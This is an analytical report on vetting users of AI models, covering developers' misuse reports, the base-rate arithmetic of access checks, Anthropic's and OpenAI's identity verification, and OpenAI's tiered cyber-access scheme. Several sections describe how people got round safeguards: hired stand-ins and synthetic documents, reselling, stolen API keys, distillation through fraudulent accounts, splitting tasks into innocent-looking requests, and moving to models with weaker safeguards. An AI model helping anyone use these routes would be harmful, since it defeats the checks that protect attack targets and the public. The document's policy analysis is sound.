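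The cases also include Iranian propaganda institutions, Russian state media staff, and commercial spyware vendors and state security bodies that used Claude to build surveillance tools. In a few biology cases, Anthropic found scientists doing work that could help make either weapons or medicines, but it does not claim that they intended harm.

Anthropic concludes from the cyber cases that state attackers and criminals now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. It argues that states used to have more skilled staff, but AI now does much of that work for anyone. The cases do show individuals running campaigns that would once have needed a team.

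But cases chosen for being notable are a poor test of what the average unskilled user can achieve, because those who tried and failed are unlikely to appear. Training still mattered in some cases. Anthropic says the users in the weapons cases, which included a guided rocket and a drone swarm, already had the relevant expertise and hardware. People, rather than the models, also generally decided whom to attack and how to profit.

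If Anthropic is even partly right, capable models make developers' task harder. Developers could once assume that most people with bad intentions lacked the skill to do serious damage, and concentrate on the few who had it. That assumption is now weaker, so they have to rely more on judging intent.

### How OpenAI's and Google's reports compare

OpenAI and Google also publish reports on the misuse they find, which describe a similar mix of users. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and false police notices, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel and an index of national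 "sovereignty" that favored Russia. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that influence campaigns often fail to find an audience. The Russian campaign seems to have reached relatively few people, and most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response. The exceptions were mainly state broadcasters, which already had audiences. How much a user can achieve with a model's output in influence work therefore depends a good deal on what the user has outside the model, such as an existing audience.

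The companies' reports differ more on how far AI has changed attackers' methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that users were adding AI to their existing methods to work more efficiently, rather than building new methods around it. A month later, Anthropic described the GTG-1002 operation, which the attackers had built around the model.

Both can be right, since OpenAI's examples were a hacker and a scam network, while GTG-1002 was the most dangerous attacker Anthropic had seen. The products may also matter, because a chat window is very useful to a scammer, while a coding agent is well suited to running an attack.

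Google's reports on how attackers use AI changed noticeably during 2026. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains, with attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software faster. By May, Google was describing AI use on an "industrial scale". In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. In November, Google announced that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold".

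Google's account agrees with Anthropic's account of more autonomous attacks by people with fewer resources. It is stronger evidence than a second Anthropic report would be, because Google draws on its own observations of Gemini and of other companies' tools. The two accounts are still not fully independent, since the companies share information and have similar interests. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), for example, presents the shift to autonomous attacks together with a Google product that defends against them.

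A ban by one company may not stop a user, who can carry on with another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. The Chinese dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures, so each developer saw only part of the operation. Companies can help each other find misuse by sharing information. Anthropic, for example, found a political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI about users who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

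### What bans leave uncounted

Anthropic looks for misuse with detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, so its cases reflect where it and its partners look. For instance, it began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after outside researchers sent a tip. An operation that no filter flagged and nobody reported would not appear in the June study or the September report.

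Safeguards also affect which misuse appears in the evidence. None of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic attributes this to the stronger safeguards on these models. Attackers may also have chosen models that refused less often, in which case the safeguards moved some of the misuse to other models. Either way, the cases mostly involve weaker models, so they may be a poor guide to who would misuse a stronger one.

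Most importantly for vetting, bans do not provide a base rate. Guru and colleagues don't report how many accounts Anthropic banned in total, or how many people used Claude for legitimate security work. Without the second figure, nobody can say whether malicious users make up 1 in 20 of the people who ask for help with exploits or 1 in 20,000.

Two of Anthropic's findings suggest that the share of people who misuse models can be low even in groups that give reason for suspicion. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the Russian developers of the drone swarm did only ordinary freelance work. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These findings are a reason not to treat everyone in a suspicious group as a likely attacker, though neither figure is a base rate for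 applicants.

### One check applied to 100,000 people

The base rate determines how many honest people a check turns away for each malicious one it stops. In an invented example, 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The developer's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. Few real checks are likely to do this well.

The check refuses 90 of the 100 malicious applicants and admits the other 10. It also refuses 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate applicants, or 5%. Fewer than 2% of the people it refuses are malicious, so very little can be inferred about a person from a refusal. About 1 in 9,500 admitted applicants is malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all applicants.

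Whether the refusals are justified depends on what the refused people lose and what the ten could do. Refusing 4,995 people may be justified if the model can shut down a hospital's network, especially if they can still use the ordinary version. It probably isn't justified if the model explains common software weaknesses.

Now suppose the developer leaves ordinary use open to all 100,000 and applies the same check only to people who want the model to write working exploits. Suppose also that 2,000 people want this, including all 100 malicious ones. The results of the two policies, again with invented numbers, are:

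| | Check everyone | Check only those who want exploits |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious people stopped | 90 | 90 |
| Malicious people admitted | 10 | 10 |
| Legitimate people refused | 4,995 | 95 |
| Malicious share of those refused | 1.8% | 49% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but it wrongly flags far fewer people in the second because malicious applicants make up 5% of those checked instead of 0.1%. This supports designs such as Wybitul's, which check users only when they ask for something sensitive. The advantage shrinks if malicious users can get what they need from the unchecked version, as some in Anthropic's cases did by splitting their work into innocent-looking requests.

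The developer could also let refused applicants appeal. For the first column, suppose a human reviewer approves 95% of the legitimate people who were refused and wrongly approves 10% of the malicious ones. About 250 legitimate people would remain without access instead of 4,995, and 19 malicious people would get access instead of 10. The reviewer would have to read up to 5,085 appeals, nearly all from honest people, and might well become less careful.

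A developer faces the same statistical problem when it sets stricter terms for a whole group. Refusing all students help with security work because of the two engineering undergraduates would exclude many people who are learning to defend networks, and two known cases don't show how common misuse is among students. A student who meant harm could also apply as a freelancer or through a company. Group membership is more useful for judging what a person needs. For instance, it can justify giving a student a practice network to attack, without assuming anything about the student's honesty.

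Counting people also ignores how much harm each one does. The ten malicious applicants who pass are likely to be the best prepared, so a check that stops 90% of malicious applicants may prevent much less than 90% of the damage.

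## Identity checks on the general public

Most people who use an AI model never apply for special access. They open an account with an email address, and the developer knows little about them beyond what they type and where they connect from. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a passport or similar document, and sometimes for a live photograph of their face. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, a company spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases where Anthropic saw signs of fraud or abuse.

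Anthropic mainly checks accounts that already look suspicious. This should prevent many of the wrongful refusals that honest users would face if it checked everyone at sign-up.

### How Anthropic's check works

*Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for a check: when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety and compliance measures. It does not name the capabilities. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic says it can demand a check when it detects signs that someone is reselling Claude without permission or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail to verify.

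Anthropic's identity check requires a physical, unexpired, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries but refuses photocopies, scans, licences stored on a phone, temporary paper documents, and student or employee cards. It may also ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. Anyone verifying on behalf of an organisation must also provide its legal name, address and registration number.

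Persona Identities, an American company that checks identities for other businesses, collects and holds the images. Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, but its staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic is the data controller, meaning it decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic has promised not to train its models on the data.

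A user whose photograph is too blurred to read gets several attempts and can then contact Anthropic. A user who is banned after verification can appeal to Anthropic's Safeguards team. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed four possible reasons for a ban, including opening the account from an unsupported location and being under 18. The newer version mentions only repeated violations of Anthropic's policies or terms, so a banned user now has less information to use in an appeal.

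In July 2026 Anthropic added identity checks to its privacy policy. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business customers, who have separate contracts. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the data include the identity document and its number, the user's date of birth, a photo or video of the face, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of a face that software can compare with another image.

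Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said the change affected only a "small subset" of users. Anthropic had flagged their accounts without banning them, and the check let them appeal the flag, the Miami Herald reported.

The policy describes the data that Anthropic collects "if you choose to do so". Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer whom PPC Land quotes, objects that consent under European data protection law is valid only when refusing does the person no harm, and that the policy doesn't tell users what happens if they refuse. According to the September report, users who refuse lose their account if it shows signs of resale or an unsupported location. Anthropic's policy also lists other legal grounds, including its legitimate interests, so the company may not have to rely on consent. But European law protects biometric data more strictly than ordinary personal data, and a regulator might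 not accept those grounds for a face scan.

### OpenAI's check and the age checks

OpenAI started a year earlier, with organisations. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes Verified Organization, a process that gave organisations access to advanced models through the API once they passed. OpenAI has since extended it. According to *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business verification, identity verification or both. Business verification can include tax or registration numbers, a description of the organisation's activities or intended use, and evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for it. The identity check is much like Anthropic's.

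The biggest difference between the two companies' checks is that a customer who fails OpenAI's keeps their existing access, while a suspected reseller who fails Anthropic's loses their Claude account. OpenAI's approach fits Wybitul's argument that a check should give people access they would not otherwise have. Anthropic's can remove a reseller who is already a customer, which OpenAI's cannot do by itself, but each mistake harms an honest user more.

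OpenAI is stricter about correcting mistakes. Its staff cannot manually override a result or give further details about it, though some applicants may be able to retry or appeal. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer working alone describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card, which is in Chinese, for an account whose details were in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked. The programmer then changed the account to match the English name on a passport but could not try again. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but it shows how an honest applicant with a valid document can fail the check and be unable to retry.

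OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This limit makes it harder to verify many accounts with one passport, but it also hinders honest people with two roles, such as a freelancer who runs the OpenAI accounts of two small companies.

Age checks require less information than full identity checks. Anthropic allows only adults to use the consumer version of Claude, and it disables accounts that seem to belong to minors. The owner can then prove their age through Yoti, a separate verification company. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* lists three methods: a selfie from which software estimates the person's age, a photo of an identity document, or an app that confirms only that its owner is over 18. Yoti deletes the images after checking them, and Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result.

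An age check that does not tell Anthropic who the user is cannot stop a banned adult from coming back. The check is also triggered by an automated guess that may be wrong. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude's account bans, describes a user in mainland China who expected for over a year to lose the account because of its location. Anthropic eventually closed it because its system classified the user as under 18.

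### What a matching face establishes

In a remote identity check, software usually runs three tests. It examines whether an identity document looks genuine and unaltered, compares the portrait on the document with a selfie, and looks for signs that a live person, not a picture, is in front of the camera. A pass is good evidence that a person who resembles the portrait on an apparently genuine document took part in the check.

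The result is less informative about the account, because the person in the selfie may have opened it for someone else or may hand over the password an hour later. A pass also doesn't show what the user intends. The deterrence that Wybitul expects from identity checks depends on an investigator being able to find the user. It gives people using their own names a strong reason for caution, but hardly affects someone who has paid a stranger to take the selfie.

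An identity document is also poor evidence of where someone is, which is what Anthropic's regional rules mostly concern. A Russian passport doesn't show that its holder is in Russia. Some documents don't show citizenship either. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most American states omit citizenship and that foreigners on a visa can get one. A developer that had to exclude foreign nationals, as the US government demanded for two Claude models in June 2026, would need a different check.

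Each test can also reject the real owner of a document (a false rejection) or accept somebody else (a false acceptance). *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One product treated demographic groups about equally but rejected 10.5% of genuine users, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

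An identity check with a false rejection rate of 10.5% would turn away about 1,050 of 10,000 honest people. If failures were random, a second attempt would reduce this to about 110. But someone with a worn document or an old photo is likely to fail again for the same reason, so retries would help less than that, which makes human review more important.

False acceptances can vary much more between groups. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. The rates were generally highest for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa. An impostor from one of these groups therefore has a better chance of passing an identity check with the document of somebody from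 the same group. Algorithms have improved since 2019, so the differences may now be smaller. Neither study measured the checks that Persona runs for Anthropic or OpenAI.

Outsiders can't calculate an error rate for Claude's identity checks. As of 12 November, Anthropic had published no total for the checks or the account closures that followed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The closest available figures cover appeals against bans of every kind. From July to December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026, 袁 reports, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

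About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The figures do not show how many people had a good case and gave up. They do show that Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in six months.

### Borrowed faces and stolen keys

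Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reported in November that sellers of Claude accounts in China were using synthetic documents and hiring people to pose as the account holders to pass the identity check. The use of stand-ins suggests that the selfie has made fake accounts harder to produce, since a seller now has to find a living person, but the effect on buyers is mostly a higher price.

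Brokers had already built a market in which buyers don't need their own accounts. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes them reselling access to people in China. This means one verified account can serve many people Anthropic has never checked.

Companies can also get around the rules. Anthropic bars any firm that is more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the firm operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*). A registration number shows that a firm exists, but not always who controls it. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites reports that Chinese companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

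Enforcement also costs Anthropic revenue. According to 袁, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its policies or terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.65 billion and $2.3 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't measure the size of the grey market, but it shows that many violators were paying customers for a while before Anthropic caught them.

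An attacker can avoid the identity check by stealing an API key, the secret code that a customer's software uses to reach the model. Anthropic found that in one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker took a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even if the key's owner had passed every check, the attacker's requests would still have arrived under the owner's name. Only monitoring how the key is used can reveal this kind of theft.

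The largest fake-account networks serve distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when somebody does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. In February 2026, as 袁 recounts, it accused DeepSeek and others of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies and gave figures for five of them:

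| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

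The other two companies relied on intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner. These attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names. But Anthropic made them with high confidence and could see the traffic directly, which outsiders can't.

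Most of these campaigns took place after Anthropic had introduced identity checks, but the accounts may not have passed them. Anthropic checks only some users, and its report doesn't specify which accounts it had asked to verify. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Banned accounts would be harder to replace if Anthropic verified every user and let each person verify only one account, since 5,000 new accounts would need 5,000 new people. However, Anthropic would then have to ask millions of ordinary users for a passport.

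Some people whose requests reached Claude through the fake accounts did not know that they were using it. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. The users included engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau and an IT worker handling data from a Russian defence agency. Even a perfect check on whoever opened the accounts would not have identified these people. Their code, passwords and personal information went to an American company, and they had no chance to object.

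### Who gets shut out

In October 2026, people with Russian passports began complaining that they had lost their Claude accounts immediately after verifying their identity. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and had paid for the subscription two days earlier, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Users in Georgia and Armenia also reported losing their accounts after verification. One of them published a message in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations without naming any.

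Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and its published rules do not mention citizenship. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the rules exclude people located in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and those companies' employees, even when they work abroad. A Russian living in New Zealand would therefore be excluded if they worked remotely for a Moscow firm, but not if they worked for a local one.

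The bans might have been based on the passport alone, or on the passport and other signals, such as an earlier connection from Russia. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. Reports from Chinese citizens also suggest that certain passports did not lead automatically to a ban. Some passed the identity check and kept their accounts. Another passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, according to EconoTimes.

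If Anthropic does treat a passport as evidence of location, emigrants are subject to the worst errors. Someone who left Russia because of its government still has a Russian passport and may not have a residence permit elsewhere. Meduza notes that the reported bans affected people without such a permit. A reseller in China, however, can hire a stand-in with a passport from a supported country. It would be fairer to let users show a visa, a lease or a local employment contract when their passport doesn't seem to match their location, but that would require human reviewers and more personal documents.

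OpenAI's users have faced similar uncertainty. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on its developer forum, a user asks whether having a Russian document makes someone ineligible wherever they live, and another participant complains that Persona gives very little information about which countries it supports. People may also have no acceptable document. Neither company accepts a driving licence that exists only on a phone, or a temporary paper one issued while the driver waits for a replacement.

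### Privacy and the case against collecting faces

Many users object to Persona itself. Founders Fund, an investment firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which supplies surveillance technology to US immigration authorities. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replies in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* that Thiel is not on the company's board and has no role in its operations or decisions.

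In early 2026, the messaging service Discord dropped a plan to use Persona for age checks after users protested and researchers found some of Persona's code exposed on servers authorised for US government use. Gizmodo also reports that researchers found Persona comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists. According to Biometric Update, Persona fixed the exposure and denied working with federal agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security.

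How long Persona keeps the images matters more than who owns it, because people cannot change their faces after a theft the way they can change a password. The State of AI reports that an Anthropic spokesperson did not say when Persona deletes the images, whereas Roblox, a gaming platform that also uses Persona, has said that it deletes users' images immediately after processing. Anthropic says that Persona encrypts the data, may use them only for verification and fraud prevention, and asks for no more than it needs. These limits are useful, but they do not reduce what a thief could take from records that still exist.

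A company that immediately deletes everything, however, can't enforce a limit of one account per person or recognise someone it has already banned. It might keep a coded form of the document number and delete the photographs, which would expose less data. Appeals would then be harder, because a reviewer would have to ask for the photographs again.

The check may also change what people are willing to ask. Users might hesitate to discuss an illness, an affair or a plan to leave a violent partner if their passport is linked to their account. Anthropic separates flagged conversations from users' identities but can reconnect them to enforce its rules, PPC Land reports, and it will hand over verification data when the law requires it. Some users have said publicly that they will leave, but such complaints are weak evidence of how many people ask less, particularly as Anthropic checks only a small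 subset of users.

### Keeping an anonymous tier

A developer could allow ordinary use without proof of identity, keep strong safeguards on for all unverified users, and ask for identification only when someone wants more access. OpenAI comes close to this by letting unverified customers keep their existing access. "Anonymous" here means that the developer holds no identity document for the user, though it may still hold an email address, payment details and a record of connections.

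Such a tier keeps the model available to emigrants whose passports would exclude them and to people with private questions, and it reduces the number of stored face images that could be stolen. It may also weaken the market for borrowed identities, because an adult who can get help with a tax form or a school project without a passport has little reason to rent somebody else's. KGI's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) similarly suggests that children may have less reason to evade an online age check when failing it gives them safer default settings that don't spoil the service.

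Without identity checks, safeguards have to prevent misuse on their own, and there is some evidence that they can. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, the strongest Claude model open to the public, and gave up when the model's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then moved to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The safeguards protected Fable without anyone having to know who was behind the accounts, but because users can switch models, the safety of an anonymous tier depends on the model in it with the weakest safeguards.

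Refusals are less useful against distillation in general, because most of the requests concern ordinary coding and reasoning. Distillation is easier to detect by the number of requests. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 for each. A daily limit on unverified accounts would force a company to open many more of them, though it would also inconvenience a programmer whose coding agent sends hundreds of requests in an afternoon. Anthropic already uses two measures that don't require identity documents. It looks for groups of accounts that belong to one organisation, and it has Claude summarise its reasoning so that copied answers are less useful for training.

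An anonymous tier is least useful to people whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects. Showing a passport shouldn't be enough to get them fuller answers, so the schemes for security professionals require evidence about the work as well as the person.

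## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for security professionals, as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals. Researchers and teams who wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in free software and critical infrastructure.

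In April OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Individuals applied on a website and companies applied through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Members who gave further proof that they were defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of four models that OpenAI trained that year to refuse fewer security requests.

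| Model | Announced in 2026 | How it differs from the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Refuses less and can analyse a finished program without its source code |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May | Refuses less, with roughly the same skill |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | Refuses much less and is better at some specialised tasks, such as turning known flaws into exploits |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks |

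Approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly changed which requests the model would fulfill, while approval for GPT-6 Cyber also gives the user a more skilled model. Approving the wrong person is therefore a more serious mistake now.

### One request at three levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of the three levels of access the scheme had by May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer classifier-triggered refusals, for work such as analysing malicious software or checking that a fix works. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for a smaller group whose work included attacking systems with permission.

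In OpenAI's first example, a user names a publicly known flaw in web software and asks for a working demonstration of the attack, with documentation. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either shows a warning that the chat was flagged or offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. For an approved defender, the same model writes the attack, builds a deliberately vulnerable server and tests the attack on it.

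The user then asks to test the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 now declines even if the user is an approved defender, and offers to help check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to attack the website and tests it on the practice server.

Nothing in the second request shows that the website's owner has agreed. OpenAI shortened the examples for publication, and it says it combines this level with stronger verification, monitoring and limits on approved uses. Still, the answer changes because of the account's level, and the model gets no evidence about the target. OpenAI's rules allow members to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and members attest to this. The scheme therefore seems to rely mostly on the user's word for authorisation.

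In May OpenAI listed credential theft among the activities that its safeguards would continue to block for approved defenders, along with hiding inside a network, deploying malicious software and breaking into other people's systems. In August it published its models' responses to a request for a Mac program that gets around the password prompts and reads a browser's stored cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with and without its outer filters, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester imitating a thief needs the same program as the thief, so at this level of access a ban on credential theft can only prohibit doing it without permission.

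### Access after the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company could no longer rule out this rating for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to a model.

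OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely two days later but limited its use for advanced security work to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies already in Trusted Access for Cyber, and OpenAI declined to name the organisations. For everyone else, OpenAI had made the model harder to trick. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

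OpenAI also profiles users who never apply for Trusted Access. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The public therefore has two levels of access. OpenAI's announcements of the model don't list the signals that lead to a flag, so an honest user would find it hard to contest one.

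Since August, OpenAI has called the two levels above the standard one Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table describes them as of late November 2026, based on OpenAI's help pages.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any user | Approved adults and organisations | Approved businesses, and some individuals by exception |
| What OpenAI checks | No application needed | Identity or company details, and the planned work | The same, with separate approval and stronger verification |
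| Intended work | Reviewing and repairing code, planning defences | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, testing repairs | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits |
| Models that refuse less | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Those four, newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |

GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval in addition to Red. Blue members can use Astra, but ordinarily with the same refusals as the public. OpenAI says it is working to change this. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that the company was letting more organisations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work through Blue. Even Red members still face some refusals, and OpenAI's policy against cyber abuse applies at every level.

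Account security is now a large part of the scheme. An individual needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device holding a secret nobody can copy. OpenAI turns off password sign-in and text and email codes for these accounts. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Organisations follow a separate procedure, and those with Red access must use single sign-on with a second login factor, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). To use GPT-6 Cyber through the programming interface, an organisation must also register the internet addresses its requests come from.

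These rules make it harder for attackers to break into the accounts of trusted defenders, a danger that proponents of differential access foresaw. A stolen password is no longer enough to get in. But the key doesn't stop its owner from misusing the model or lending the key to someone else. The rules also mean that a member who loses every key and recovery code may never get the account back.

Approval does not turn on the extra access automatically. In an organisation, an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and with newer models the user usually has to select it for each request as well. This ties the extra access to a task more closely than a permanent change to the account would. OpenAI therefore vets the organisation and relies on it to choose trustworthy employees. A security firm can employ someone who is attacking its clients, as the ransomware negotiator's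 conviction showed.

### Who decides who may defend themselves

OpenAI gave its fullest argument for the scheme in April. It argued that the danger of a security model depends on the user, the trust signals around that user and the level of access, as well as on the model itself, so a developer can keep a general model widely available and ask for stronger evidence before unlocking the riskier capabilities. OpenAI did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and planned to automate the decisions over time.

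Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, put the point more bluntly to reporters: "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers." Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports the remark and contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's decision at the time to give its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations.

Using an automated rule has much to recommend it. No team of reviewers could properly interview thousands of applicants, and reviewers who are short of time will tend to approve companies they have heard of. An automated rule treats a technician at a small hospital the same as one at a large bank. It can also answer quickly, which matters to someone whose network is under attack.

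The facts that are easiest to check automatically are weak evidence of an applicant's intentions. Software can establish that an applicant is over 18, lives in a supported region, pays for a plan and owns the right kind of key, but a criminal can meet all these conditions. Meeting them mostly shows that the account is secure and that a real person opened it. A history of reporting security flaws or a client's confirmation of a planned test would be better evidence, but someone usually has to interpret it, and even a good record can mislead, as the case of the extortionist who claimed to have earned bug bounties shows.

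Besides identity and intended use, OpenAI considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement. This is a reasonable way to decide who would do the most good with limited access, but it probably favours a large security vendor over a careful person who looks after one small company's network.

Applicants also cannot tell whether OpenAI applied its criteria correctly. OpenAI's support staff can neither change a decision nor explain it, which is also true of the company's check on organisations. People in unsupported regions cannot qualify, whatever their record. A rule may be objective, in that software applies it identically to everyone, and still look arbitrary to the person it excludes.

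A fault in automated verification can also affect every applicant checked while it lasts, rather than only one, as when a human reviewer misreads a document. By late November OpenAI had found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue members affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access.

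As the models became more capable, OpenAI moved away from its April principle against choosing users centrally, at the top of the scheme. In August it offered Red to approved individuals as well as organisations. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, and OpenAI was giving GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group of Red customers.

That is defensible given what the model can do. Shao reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. They also found 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser. One malicious member could use this model to do a great deal of damage before anyone noticed.

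Automated criteria seem better suited to Blue, where a mistake does less harm. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of the most sensitive requests even from a Blue account, so an impostor would have gotten little help with them.

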